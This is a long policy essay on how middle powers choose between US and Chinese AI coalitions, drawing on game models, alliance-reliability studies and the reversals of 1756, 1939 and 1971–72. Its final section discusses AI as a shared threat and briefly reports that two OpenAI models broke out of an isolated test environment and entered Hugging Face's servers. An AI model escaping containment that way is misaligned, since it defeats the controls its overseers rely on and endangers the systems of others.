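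The example leaves out several things that could reverse the answer, including whether the leader will keep its promises. In his 1985 article, Walt warned that joining the dominant power means trusting in its "continued benevolence". Wikisum's notes on Walt's book add that the stronger partner therefore has to make sacrifices to make its commitments believable. If there is an even chance that the winner will abandon its partner and leave it with 2, being on the winning side is worth only 6, and committing can never beat a hedge worth 6. A formal study of alliances between rivals, *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, likewise concludes that it is generally better to bandwagon with friends and to balance with enemies.

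Joining also changes the odds, which the example treats as fixed. Schweller describes bandwagoning as positive feedback, because each success attracts more followers. Suppose that five countries will commit to the leader when its chance of winning exceeds 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and that each new partner raises the chance by five points. At 49%, nobody moves. At 51%, the first country joins and lifts the chance to 56%, which brings in the second, and so on until all five have joined. A two-point change in opinion has moved all five, which is one way a realignment could happen suddenly without a dramatic event. The process can also reverse if the leader suffers a setback.

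A state that hedges now can commit later, when it knows more, although the leader may keep its best terms for states that join early. A state can also choose differently for different uses, such as relying on American chips for its armed forces while running a Chinese model in its tax office.

### The exclusivity letter and Kazakhstan

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment rather than a membership subscription, and ruled out also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it, and the State Department declined to comment.

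The letter did not mention China, but its immediate target was the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. Brookings worries more that the letter's broad wording could also cover joint projects among Europe, Japan and South Korea that do not involve China.

In the example above, the letter would lower the value of hedging from 6 towards 4. This makes a choice more likely, but not necessarily a choice for Washington. Kazakhstan has long borders with China and Russia, and trades heavily with both. Suppose Chinese retaliation would lower its payoff from joining the United States by 3, whichever side ends up leading. Committing to the United States would then be worth 7 if the United States leads and −1 if it does not. With hedging worth 4, Kazakhstan would commit only if it put the chance of an American victory above (4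 + 1)/(7 + 1), or 62.5%. A less confident government would not commit to Washington, and if it had to leave one of the groupings, it might well leave Pax Silica.

Kazakhstan also gives up very little by hedging through double membership, because its AI sector depends on whose chips and models it uses. An exclusivity rule on membership would not change that unless Washington tied it to export licences.

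Washington does not seem to have enforced the rule, at least against a partner it valued. In November it accepted Singapore, the other state in both groupings, as a signatory of the San Francisco Declaration. The chip licensing requirements it imposed on Singapore that month were a response to diversion. The letter is therefore better evidence of what some officials wanted than of American policy.

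### Four options for middle powers

Analysts at Chatham House, a London think tank, set out four options for states that cannot match the United States or China but do not want to give in.

| Option | What the state does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, with ASML | Large investment in a niche that may lose its value |
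| Align | Commits to one great power in return for access and support | The United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project | Little room for manoeuvre if the patron's priorities change, and exclusion from the rival's technology |
| Pool | Shares spending, rules and bargaining power with other middle powers | The European Union's joint supercomputers and common AI law | Slow collective decisions, and still no match for the great powers in scale |
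| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with domestic strengths | Japan | Higher technical costs, and suspicion from several sides |

Japan is a doubtful example of hedging between the great powers. It buys American chips and cloud services while developing its own Japanese-language models, which reduces its dependence on the United States without moving it closer to China. A government can diversify its suppliers this way within a firm alliance. Political hedging requires real ties with the other side, and those ties carry a greater risk of punishment.

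States can combine the options. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, and keep national control over how they use the results. They would work inside Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's and alongside it elsewhere. It also advises them to concentrate on systems such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care more about who controls the equipment than about its price. Competing with China on price would be hopeless, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

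Which option works best depends partly on decisions in Washington and Beijing. In *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, Anton Leicht argues that neither government has settled what winning the race would mean, and that the answer will narrow everyone else's choices:

- If both powers treat AI mainly as a military asset, they will share their best chips and models only with trusted partners. A middle power will have to pick a patron, make itself costly to cut off and show that it can prevent leaks.
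- If both treat AI as a commodity like oil, a middle power mostly needs enough income to buy it, and can make deals with both sides. Leicht thinks this may be the most stable outcome.
- If the United States restricts its best systems while China spreads cheap ones, a middle power will have to choose between costly access to the most advanced AI and an easier partnership with China. A country that chose the cheaper partner would be in trouble if the restricted systems later proved essential to its security.

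Leicht also describes a middle course, in which a great power grants access to AI in return for exclusive loyalty. He sees the Biden administration's tiered chip licensing as an attempt at this.

Events since he wrote have most closely resembled the mismatch in which the United States is restrictive and China is open, though only roughly, since American firms still sell chips and AI services to most of the world. A middle power can still deal with both sides in ordinary commercial uses, but it has much less freedom in anything that resembles military use.

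### Do states have to choose?

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that middle powers "must choose a larger system to lean into". During the Cold War, countries such as Egypt, India and Yugoslavia could extract aid from rival superpowers, which were willing to pay for loyalty. Beckley says the United States and China now care less about allegiance than about controlling the finance, technology and minerals that others depend on. He allows that a few large states, including India, may keep more freedom than most.

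His colleague Drezner, in *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, replies that this assumes two great powers competing hard for partners, which he does not see. The Trump administration has shown little interest in sub-Saharan Africa, leaving the region open to China. It has also accommodated China, and both governments adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in 2026. Drezner thinks the real dilemma in East Asia is how closely to follow the United States as it moves towards China.

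The draft letter and the November chip rule both came after Drezner wrote, and they show that parts of the US government still want to limit Chinese influence in AI. The three-way summit in Shenzhen fits his view better. Beckley's reasoning also leaves more room for hedging than his conclusion suggests. If Washington cares more about controlling chips than about loyalty, it may tolerate a partner's ties to China as long as the chips are not diverted. That partner would have to satisfy American inspectors, which is demanding but does not require choosing a side.

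The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Strategic Choices for Middle Powers Navigating U.S.-China Competition* contrasts two American scholars' views on a related question, how power is distributed in the world. Jennifer Lind counts only two great powers, which would mean that states can diversify their trade but cannot put off a choice about security indefinitely. Emma Ashford sees a more fragmented world with room for flexible coalitions, and warns that American tariffs on allies could drive them towards other arrangements.

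The foundation doubts that equal distance from both powers is sustainable, partly because China punishes governments that displease it. It cites an Australian count of 152 cases of Chinese coercion between 2010 and 2020, affecting 27 countries and the European Union. It instead proposes "hardened engagement", which means continuing to trade with China while finding second suppliers for vital goods and working more closely on security with like-minded partners. This is realistic for a US ally such as Canada but would be harder for Kazakhstan, which has fewer security partners.

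Some states might benefit from standing between the two sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have both technical ability and some freedom of manoeuvre. Tran argues that rival governments struggle to judge each other's systems and promises because even developers cannot fully explain how their models work. A third country with trusted auditors and certification schemes could do some of that assessment for both. Tran identifies three ways such states use their position: delaying commitments, aligning with different partners on different issues, and translating between competing sets of rules.

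An intermediary needs the trust of both sides. South Korea hosts American troops under a defence treaty, and India has a disputed border with China. Singapore looks the most plausible of the three, but the United States has just begun requiring licences for Singapore's chip imports. An intermediary is also useful only when the two rivals want to deal with each other but cannot do so directly. Neither side will accept its certificate if hostility hardens, and they may not need one if relations improve enough.

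### If the race has one lasting winner

Many arguments for choosing early assume that the AI race will end with one side permanently ahead. In the earlier example, this assumption rules out the outcome in which nobody leads for long, so the favourite's chance of winning is at least 50% and a hedge worth 6 is no longer worth keeping. It also makes the choice of side matter more. If backing the winner were worth 20 and backing the loser nothing, the state would commit at a chance of only 30%.

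Alignment therefore looks more attractive, and hedging at most delays the choice. A specialised supplier would have reason to bargain early. ASML's machines give the Netherlands influence while the contest lasts, but a winner with far better AI might no longer need them. The Dutch could try to trade this influence for long-term guarantees.

Pooling becomes harder to justify if the pool cannot produce the winner. Its members could still use it to bargain together over the terms on which they join the leader, or to balance by supporting the weaker side so that nobody wins. The belief in a final winner increases the potential reward for joining the leader, but it also makes that reward less certain and strengthens the case for balancing, because a state that nobody can challenge has little need to honour its promises.

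The evidence for one lasting winner is mixed. Leicht estimated in July 2025 that the leading open models were about half a year behind the best closed ones, and Tran cites a lag of five to twelve months. In September 2026 Brookings still described Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier. Such a lag may matter greatly in war, but it has not shut followers out of the market. These comparisons can understate the gap because they cover published models, and a company may not release its strongest system.

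Investment is clearer evidence of an American lead. Brookings cites estimates that private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much state funding. A spending advantage could last for years without deciding who wins, because followers can copy methods for less than leaders spend to discover them. China's position in robotics also suggests that different countries may lead in different uses of AI.

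Much of the disagreement is about whether automated AI research will widen a lead faster than followers can copy the results. If it does, the steady gaps of recent years are a poor guide to future ones. If it does not, a middle power that gives up one side's technology for a place with the winner will probably lose more than it gains. A government unsure of the answer could decide separately for each use, committing to one partner for cyber defence, where being six months behind may be dangerous, and keeping several suppliers for office software, where it matters much less.

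## Past reversals of alliances: 1756, 1939 and 1971–72

The AI coalitions of 2026 are too new to show how a government behaves once it decides to change sides, so most of the evidence comes from older alliances. In 1756 Austria left Britain for France, and Prussia left France for Britain. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, which had denounced each other for years, agreed to divide eastern Europe. In 1971–72 the United States and China began to work together against the Soviet Union. Historians remember these cases because they were dramatic, so it helps to compare them with several hundred ordinary alliances.

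### 1756: Austria and Prussia exchange partners

For much of the early eighteenth century, Britain and Austria were partners against France. The partnership soured during the War of the Austrian Succession (1740–48). Frederick II of Prussia seized Silesia, a valuable Austrian province, and Britain pressed the Austrian ruler, Maria Theresa, to let him keep it. French armies also overran the Austrian Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium, and dismantled the Dutch-garrisoned fortresses there. By the end of the war, Prussia was Austria's new main enemy, but Austria's allies did not want to fight it and could not defend Austria's western lands.

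In 1749 Wenzel Anton von Kaunitz, one of Maria Theresa's advisers, argued that Austria should win over France. He spent three years as ambassador in Paris without success, because Louis XV was already allied with Prussia. Kaunitz tried again in 1755, when Britain and France were fighting in North America. His envoy approached the king through Madame de Pompadour, Louis's mistress and confidante, and began secret talks with a churchman she trusted, the Abbé de Bernis. Austria offered lands in the Netherlands if France would drop Prussia, but Louis still hesitated.

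Britain's king, George II, also ruled the German state of Hanover, which was hard to defend. To protect it, British ministers agreed in September 1755 to pay Russia to keep an army ready near the Prussian border. This alarmed Frederick II of Prussia, who offered Britain a deal. In the Convention of Westminster, signed on 16 January 1756, Britain and Prussia promised to keep foreign troops out of Germany. The agreement made Hanover safer, but it also meant that Austria could no longer expect British help in recovering Silesia.

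Frederick assumed that France would put up with his convention with Britain. A French envoy was in Berlin to discuss renewing the Franco-Prussian alliance when Frederick told him about it. Louis XV took it as an insult and let the alliance lapse. On 1 May 1756 France and Austria, rivals for more than two centuries, signed the Treaty of Versailles, in which each promised 24,000 troops if a third power attacked the other.

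The British had also wrongly assumed that Austria had no other ally to turn to and that Russia would accept their deal with Prussia. Empress Elizabeth of Russia, who wanted to fight Frederick, sided with Austria instead. Frederick saw a coalition forming and invaded Saxony in August 1756 to forestall it, which made his enemies more determined. A year after the first treaty, France promised Austria 129,000 troops and 12 million livres a year until Austria regained Silesia, which it never did. Britain's partnership with Prussia collapsed in 1762, when Britain withdrew its money and troops, but the Franco-Austrian alliance lasted in some form for more than thirty years.

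### 1939: Germany and the Soviet Union

Soviet diplomats spent the mid-1930s looking for allies against Hitler and signed a pact with France in 1935. Their trust in the Western powers fell in September 1938, when Britain and France did not invite Stalin to the Munich conference and agreed there to let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia. Even so, after Hitler occupied Prague the following March, the Soviet government proposed a three-way alliance with Britain and France.

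The talks dragged on all summer. The negotiators could not agree on what would count as "indirect" aggression against the Baltic states, and Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory to fight the Germans. The British and French military delegation travelled by slow ship and did not reach Moscow until 11 August.

German and Soviet officials had meanwhile been discussing trade. On 3 May Stalin had dismissed his foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, the leading Soviet advocate of an alliance with the West, and appointed Vyacheslav Molotov. German officials took this as encouragement. In late July a German trade official told two Soviet diplomats over dinner that a political agreement was possible, and Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, soon said the same. Hitler wanted to attack Poland before the autumn and needed Soviet neutrality first. The two governments reached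 a trade agreement on 19 August. The next day Hitler asked Stalin to receive Ribbentrop within three days, and Ribbentrop and Molotov signed their pact in the early hours of 24 August, dating it the 23rd.

In the published text of their 1939 pact, Germany and the Soviet Union each promised not to attack the other or support anyone at war with it. The promise of neutrality makes the pact an alliance in the strict sense, although neither side agreed to fight for the other. A secret protocol divided Poland between them and assigned most of the Baltic region to the Soviet Union. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Soviet troops entered from the east on 17 September.

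The 1939 German-Soviet pact shocked Japan almost as much as it shocked Poland, and the Japanese cabinet resigned. Japan had joined Germany in an agreement against international communism, and its army was fighting Soviet troops on the Mongolian border the week the pact was signed.

Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed how to divide Poland but left other questions open. When Molotov visited Berlin in November 1940, Ribbentrop invited the Soviet Union to join the Axis, the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan. Molotov asked what German troops were doing in Finland and what Germany intended in the Balkans. Most of the German foreign office favoured an alliance, but Hitler was already planning an invasion and ordered preparations to continue. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of an attack. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, 22 months into a pact meant to last ten years. Within three weeks the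 Soviet Union had signed an agreement with Britain.

### 1971–72: the United States and China

The United States had no official ties with the People's Republic of China for more than two decades after the communist victory of 1949. It recognised the rival government on Taiwan and had a defence treaty with it. China was a formal ally of the Soviet Union, but the two had quarrelled since the late 1950s, and in March 1969 their soldiers fought on a disputed river island. That summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China's leaders had reason to fear the Soviet army more than the American one, which was starting to leave Vietnam.

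President Richard Nixon wanted help in ending the Vietnam War and more leverage over Moscow. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent messages to Beijing through the leaders of Pakistan and Romania. In April 1971 China invited the American table tennis team, which was playing in Japan, to visit, and this showed both publics that a thaw was possible. In July Kissinger went to Pakistan, pretended to be ill, and flew secretly to Beijing for two days of talks with Premier Zhou Enlai. Nixon announced on television on 15 July that he would visit China.

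Japan's prime minister had followed American policy on China even though this hurt him politically, but he learned of Nixon's planned visit to China less than an hour before Nixon announced it on television in July 1971. Nixon and Kissinger had also kept most of the State Department out of the planning. In October the United Nations gave Taiwan's seat to Beijing.

Nixon visited China from 21 to 28 February 1972. The Shanghai Communiqué, the joint statement issued at the end of the visit, let each side state its own view on Taiwan. The Americans acknowledged, and did not challenge, the position that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. They gave no date for withdrawing their forces from the island. Both sides opposed attempts by any other country to dominate the region, a phrase widely understood to refer to the Soviet Union.

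In 1972 this was still a rapprochement, because each side kept its formal alliances. Washington recognised Beijing only in 1979, and the US defence treaty with Taiwan ended the following January. China let its Soviet treaty expire in 1980. By then the United States and China were actively cooperating against the Soviet Union, and they soon had joint stations in western China to monitor Soviet missile tests. The announcement was sudden, but the realignment took most of a decade, so it does not meet the test of happening faster than partners can adjust. The partnership weakened after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and lost its main purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed two years later.

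### What the three cases share

| | 1756 | 1939 | 1971–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the main threat | For Austria, from France to Prussia | None for Moscow, which still had most to fear from Germany | For China, from the United States to the Soviet Union |
| Dispute set aside | The old rivalry between France and Austria | Ideology, and rival claims in eastern Europe | Taiwan |
| Main negotiators | Kaunitz, his envoy, Bernis and Pompadour | Hitler, Ribbentrop, Stalin and Molotov | Nixon, Kissinger, Mao Zedong and Zhou |
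| Who lost a partner | Austria lost Britain, and France lost Prussia | Japan lost German support against Moscow; Britain and France lost a possible ally | Taiwan lost American recognition in stages; North Vietnam lost some of its trust in China |
| How long it lasted | France and Austria, over 30 years; Britain and Prussia, about six | 22 months | Nearly 20 years |

Small groups negotiated all three reversals. This let governments move before opponents could organise, but it also kept out people who might have spotted mistakes. When State Department officials finally saw the draft communiqué in 1972, one pointed out that it reaffirmed American commitments to Japan and South Korea but omitted the treaty with Taiwan. Kissinger had to go back to the Chinese to change it.

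The way the partners handled their disputes seems to partly explain why the US–Chinese alignment outlasted the Nazi–Soviet pact. The Americans and Chinese could leave Taiwan unresolved because neither expected to fight over it soon. Hitler and Stalin divided Poland, which gave them a shared border, and later quarrelled over Finland and the Balkans. This explanation has limits, though, because Hitler wanted Soviet land in any case.

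### What balance-of-threat theory gets right and wrong

Walt's theory explains China's choice very well. The United States was the stronger superpower, but the Soviet Union was next door, had a large army on the border and had hinted at a nuclear strike. The theory explains Austria's choice nearly as well, because Frederick was a close neighbour who had already taken a province from it by force.

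France's decision is harder to explain. Its main enemy in 1756 was Britain, and Prussia posed little danger to it. The first treaty at least kept Austria out of the British war. Under the second, France paid for a large land war over a province it had no claim to, while it lost its position in Canada and India. Louis's anger at Frederick and the hope of gains in the Netherlands explain the decision better than any threat.

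Stalin's choice contradicts the theory most directly. Hitler had written of conquering land in Russia, so the theory predicts that Stalin would side with Britain and France. One explanation is that he doubted they would fight and preferred to let the capitalist states exhaust one another. Schweller's account of bandwagoning for profit also fits, because Germany offered territory that Britain and France could not. The coalition that Walt would have predicted formed only in 1941, after Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Russia had turned to fighting Napoleon after a similar delay.

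The level of threat also doesn't explain when alliances change. Prussia had threatened Austria since 1740, and Kaunitz had his plan for an alliance with France by 1749, but the change came in 1756 because Frederick misjudged how France would react to his deal with Britain. Individual leaders mattered too. Nixon was a well-known anti-communist, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft on China, and a Democrat who visited China would have faced fiercer attacks. In Berlin in 1940, Ribbentrop and Hitler wanted opposite policies toward the Soviet Union. An observer who knew only how threatening each country was could not have predicted whose policy would prevail.

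The choice of cases also favors theories that shared enemies bring rivals together. In a contrasting case, France nearly went to war with Britain over Sudan in 1898, which might have pushed it towards Germany, Britain's other rival. But Germany had annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, and no French government could publicly accept the loss. France instead settled with Britain in 1904 by trading claims in Egypt and Morocco. A common rival was not enough to unite France and Germany because neither could drop their dispute over the annexed territory.

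### How often allies keep their promises in war

In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) found that allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time in wars from 1816 to 1944. They checked whether each war triggered the specific promise in a state's treaty and, if it did, whether the ally did what it had promised. In the early 1980s, political scientists had counted how often states joined their allies in war and found that they did so about one time in four. Leeds, Long and Mitchell argued that this measure was unfair to the allies, because many treaties promise only neutrality or consultation, and many defence pacts apply only to certain enemies or regions.

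*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003, and the rate at which allies honoured their commitments fell to 50%. The most recent estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over two centuries. The paper also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances of several states, but traces this to a small number of closely related cases.

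For defence pacts alone, the post-war record looks very poor. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reworks the data behind the 50% estimate. Wars tested defence pacts 59 times before 1945 and 43 times between 1945 and 2003. Allies honoured about 41% of these commitments overall but, it appears, only 6 of the 43 after 1945, which implies 36 of 59 (61%) in the earlier period. On this count, the United States honoured none of its commitments in the later period.

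Storm doubts that the number means what it seems to mean, for three reasons that are all persuasive:

- The data include only alliances that a war has tested. A pact that deters every attack never enters the count, and an aggressor is likely to pick victims whose allies look weak. Wars tested only 19% of the defence alliances in force between 1945 and 2003, against 53% before.
- An ally must join the fighting to get credit, with at least 1,000 troops or 100 deaths. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 the US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships to the shelled islands and the United States sent missiles, but this counts as a broken promise.
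- Wars between states are now rare, and other kinds of attack do not count. NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time it has invoked its mutual defence clause, is missing.

Some treaties are also hard to interpret. Pakistan, which had carried Nixon's messages to Beijing, belonged to an American-led alliance in Southeast Asia when it lost a war with India in December 1971. The American commitment under the alliance's treaty did not apply because it covered only communist aggression, but a separate 1959 agreement arguably did.

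Allies seem to keep clear promises more often than not, though there appears to be no good figure for the post-war period. Even a perfect figure would be of little use for understanding reversals, because most allies who fail to help stay out of the war rather than join the other side.

### Why states end alliances early

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006), published in 2007 as *Terminating Alliances*, deals more directly with changing sides. It covers 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and records how each ended. Of the three cases, only the 1939 pact could belong in such data, because the alliances of 1756 are too early and the United States and China never signed an alliance.

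| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke its terms or withdrew early | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members replaced it with different promises | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It expired on schedule | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11.2 years |
| It was still running or continued under a new treaty with the same promises | 44 | – |

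Members ended 180 of the alliances, or 59%, ahead of schedule. But the statistical analysis covers 3,878 years of alliance life, and members violated fewer than 3% of alliances in an average year.

Leeds and Savun then asked what raised the risk. They used a model that estimates the chance of an alliance ending in a given year if it has lasted until then, and compared conditions in that year with conditions when the members signed. The chance of an early end rose by

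- 88% if either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10%, in either direction;
- 62% if the combined strength of hostile neighbours and great powers facing a member had fallen by more than 30%;
- 53% if a member's political system had changed markedly, for instance towards dictatorship;
- 226% if a member formed a new alliance with an outsider.

If an alliance has a 4% chance of ending early each year, it has about a 34% chance of ending early within ten years. If a shift in power raises the yearly risk by 88%, to 7.5%, the ten-year risk rises to 54%.

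The last number in the list needs care, as Leeds and Savun say. A state that already wants to leave an alliance will look for a new partner first, so the new alliance may be a symptom of the decision to leave, though it is still useful as a warning sign. The result for falling threat is the least robust of the four, because it loses statistical significance if one changes the 30% cut-off and does not hold for broken alliances alone. The study also did not test the situation Austria faced in 1749, when the danger had moved from one neighbour to another.

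Pairs of allies that had promised to cooperate on trade or other non-military matters were 62% less likely to break the alliance, and pairs of democracies were 55% less likely than pairs of non-democracies. Formal ratification made no clear difference to the risk of violation. Contrary to the authors' expectations, requirements for close military cooperation in peacetime doubled that risk. They suggest that ambitious plans may fail early, as a 1980 scheme to merge Syria and Libya did.

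Nieman and Gibler, two other political scientists, dispute the finding on democracies. They argue that democracies tend to live in peaceful neighbourhoods, where nobody tests their promises, and that the difference disappears after accounting for this. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, a study of alliances between 1919 and 2001, reports a narrower finding that may survive the objection. Non-democracies became more likely to abandon alliances early when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the previous leader had, but democracies did not.

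That reassurance applies to treaties, but a partner that relies on American chip rules is less protected from a change of government than a U.S. ally is.

### Why many states may leave at once

These statistics treat each alliance separately. A coalition with many members has a further weakness, because one member's departure can change the others' minds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how, using riots as its main example. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person will, which is the point at which the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs. A rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so even cautious people may join a large riot.

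A government that refuses to follow a great power's export rules is in a similar position, since it is easier to punish one offender than ten. Imagine ten states in such a coalition with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first leaves without waiting for anybody. The second needs one departure, sees it and leaves. The third needs two, and so on until all ten have gone. If n(t) is the number that have left by round t, then

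n(t + 1) = the number of states whose threshold is n(t) or less

and the process stops when the number no longer grows.

If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first state still leaves, but every other state is waiting for at least two departures, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of departures falls from ten to one. Granovetter gives the same example with a crowd of 100, where changing one person's threshold reduces a riot of 100 people to one person breaking a window. The number of departures also depends on where the gap in thresholds falls. If only the sixth state's threshold rises, from 5 to 6, five states leave and five stay.

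Average opinion in a coalition is therefore a poor guide to its stability. Outsiders cannot see each government's threshold for leaving, and a government may not know its own until it has to decide. A leading power that knew the thresholds could hold the coalition together cheaply by offering better terms only to the state whose departure would lead the others to leave. A power that has to guess may spend money on a state that would have stayed anyway.

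The example also assumes that states watch one another but never plan together. In the version that stalls, one state has already left, and the second and third states both have a threshold of 2. If these two privately agree to leave together, each can count two others leaving, and the remaining seven then follow one by one. Secret talks like those of 1755 or 1971 could similarly restart a process that seemed over.

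The model only partly fits the rush to recognise Beijing. Canada and Italy recognised it in late 1970, before Kissinger's trip, and Japan, West Germany, Australia and New Zealand followed in the last months of 1972. The later states were probably reacting mainly to Nixon's change of policy rather than to the earlier recognitions. When one power matters much more than the rest, a change in its policy can lead all the others to shift at once, and counting departures will miss that. The same would be true of AI coalitions in which most members depend on American chips.

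### From armies and courts to chips

An AI coalition could still change through a bargain among a few people, since one administration controls the American chip rules. Allies would probably be among the last to know, as Japan was in 1971, because they have the most reason to object. Continuing talks with an old partner are also weak evidence that it will stay. Frederick of Prussia was hosting a French envoy when he reached an agreement with Britain in 1756, and Stalin's officials were still negotiating with the British and French when he agreed to see Ribbentrop in 1939.

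A country that buys its AI technology would take much longer to act on a new alignment than Austria did in 1756. Austria's promise of neutrality helped France as soon as it was signed, because Austria only had to keep its army at home. A country that switches from American to Chinese technology has to replace years of equipment and training. It also needs companies to cooperate, whereas Kaunitz needed only the consent of one or two monarchs and their advisers. Sudden reversals in AI are therefore likely to start with the countries that control chips or models.

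Borders mattered more in the earlier realignments than they would today. Hitler and Stalin could divide Poland with a line on a map, but the supply of advanced chips cannot be divided that way because it depends on firms in half a dozen countries. Germany also bought Soviet oil and grain until it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and Hitler invaded partly to seize those resources. An army that captured a chip factory might be unable to run it without foreign parts, software and engineers, which removes one motive for turning on a supplier.

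The findings on alliance design may be the easiest to apply. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with a fixed term were more than twice as likely to end in renegotiation as those without one, and no more likely to end in a violation. The truce on rare earths and export restrictions that Trump and Xi reached in 2025 ran for one year, so both sides knew when they would have to talk again. Linking chips to minerals, investment or research might make an AI agreement harder to abandon, as trade links seem to have done for alliances. But states that trust each other may be more willing to sign broad agreements, and Leeds and Savun could not separate the effect of the terms from that of good relations between the allies.

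## Advanced AI as a common threat: the argument and its premises

The United States and China worked together in the 1970s because both feared the Soviet Union. Some researchers and officials hope that advanced AI could bring them together again, since a system that escaped human control would endanger Americans and Chinese alike. They treat AI as a common threat, meaning a danger that each rival considers serious enough to justify joint action. The comparison with the 1970s is limited because neither country could have disbanded the Soviet army, whereas the United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI themselves and expect to gain from it.

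### Three dangers

Warnings about AI often run together three dangers:

- Loss of control: an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and nobody can stop it.
- Misuse: criminals, terrorists or other third parties use AI to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid.
- A rival's lasting dominance: one state uses AI to gain a lead in wealth or military power that the others can never close.

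Rival governments share the danger of losing control of AI and, for the most part, the danger of its misuse. They are divided over the danger that one country will use AI to dominate the others, because each government hopes for the outcome that the other fears. A president who calls AI the gravest danger facing the country may therefore be arguing for an agreement with Beijing or for a crash programme to beat it.

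Governments only partly share the threat of AI misuse. Two governments can easily agree about terrorists, but a hacker who works for one threatens only the other. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) reports that criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and that tracing the attacks involved several countries. A joint investigation of such attacks would require each government to reveal what it knows about hackers on its own territory, including any it employs.

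Small accidents also mostly harm the country where they happen. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) used the incident to argue that the United States pays too little attention to safety, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about who is to blame if AI gets out of control. A rival can benefit from an accident of this size. Countries share the danger only when an escaped system could spread across borders or nobody could shut it down.

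### The argument in five premises

The case for cooperation against a common threat needs all of these claims:

1. Advanced AI endangers every leading state, whoever builds it.
2. The leaders of those states believe this.
3. They fear it more than they fear what a rival could gain by building it first.
4. Joint action would reduce the danger.
5. Each side can be confident enough that the other is keeping its promises.

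If all five premises hold, the United States and China have reason to limit advanced AI together while they remain rivals over Taiwan, trade and much else. On its own, an agreement to do so would be a rapprochement rather than a realignment.

The best-known version of the argument starts from the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume two things. The first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race self-defeating:

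- Rivals with nuclear weapons might attack the project before it was finished, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also assumes.
- Only very rapid progress could leave every rival behind, because slow progress would give them time to copy, steal or sabotage the work. Rapid progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
- The few people who ran the system could overpower their own country's legislature, courts and army. A race to defend democracy could end it.

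Katzke and Futerman think a racing country could not avoid war through secrecy, because an enormous project would be too hard to hide. Rivals might still hold back from attacking if they expected to win the race, but the race would then be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

This shows that one common argument for racing undermines itself. It does not apply to a government that wants better AI for ordinary economic or military reasons, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that in 2024 most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead and had not committed to a race for superintelligence. Leaders may also worry less about the third danger, concentration of power, if they expect to control the system themselves.

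### A two-state game

A simple game shows how a shared danger changes the incentives. Each of two countries either restrains its development of advanced AI or races. If both restrain, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

Without a shared danger, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

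Suppose that a race by either country could end in disaster for both, and let D be the expected loss to each. For example, if a country puts the chance of disaster at 10% and the loss at 30, D is 3. The payoffs become the following, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −D, 5 − D |
| United States races | 5 − D, −D | 1 − D, 1 − D |

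If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 5 − D by racing, so restraint is better when D is above 2. Once both countries see that D is above 2, neither has a reason to race as long as it trusts the other to show restraint.

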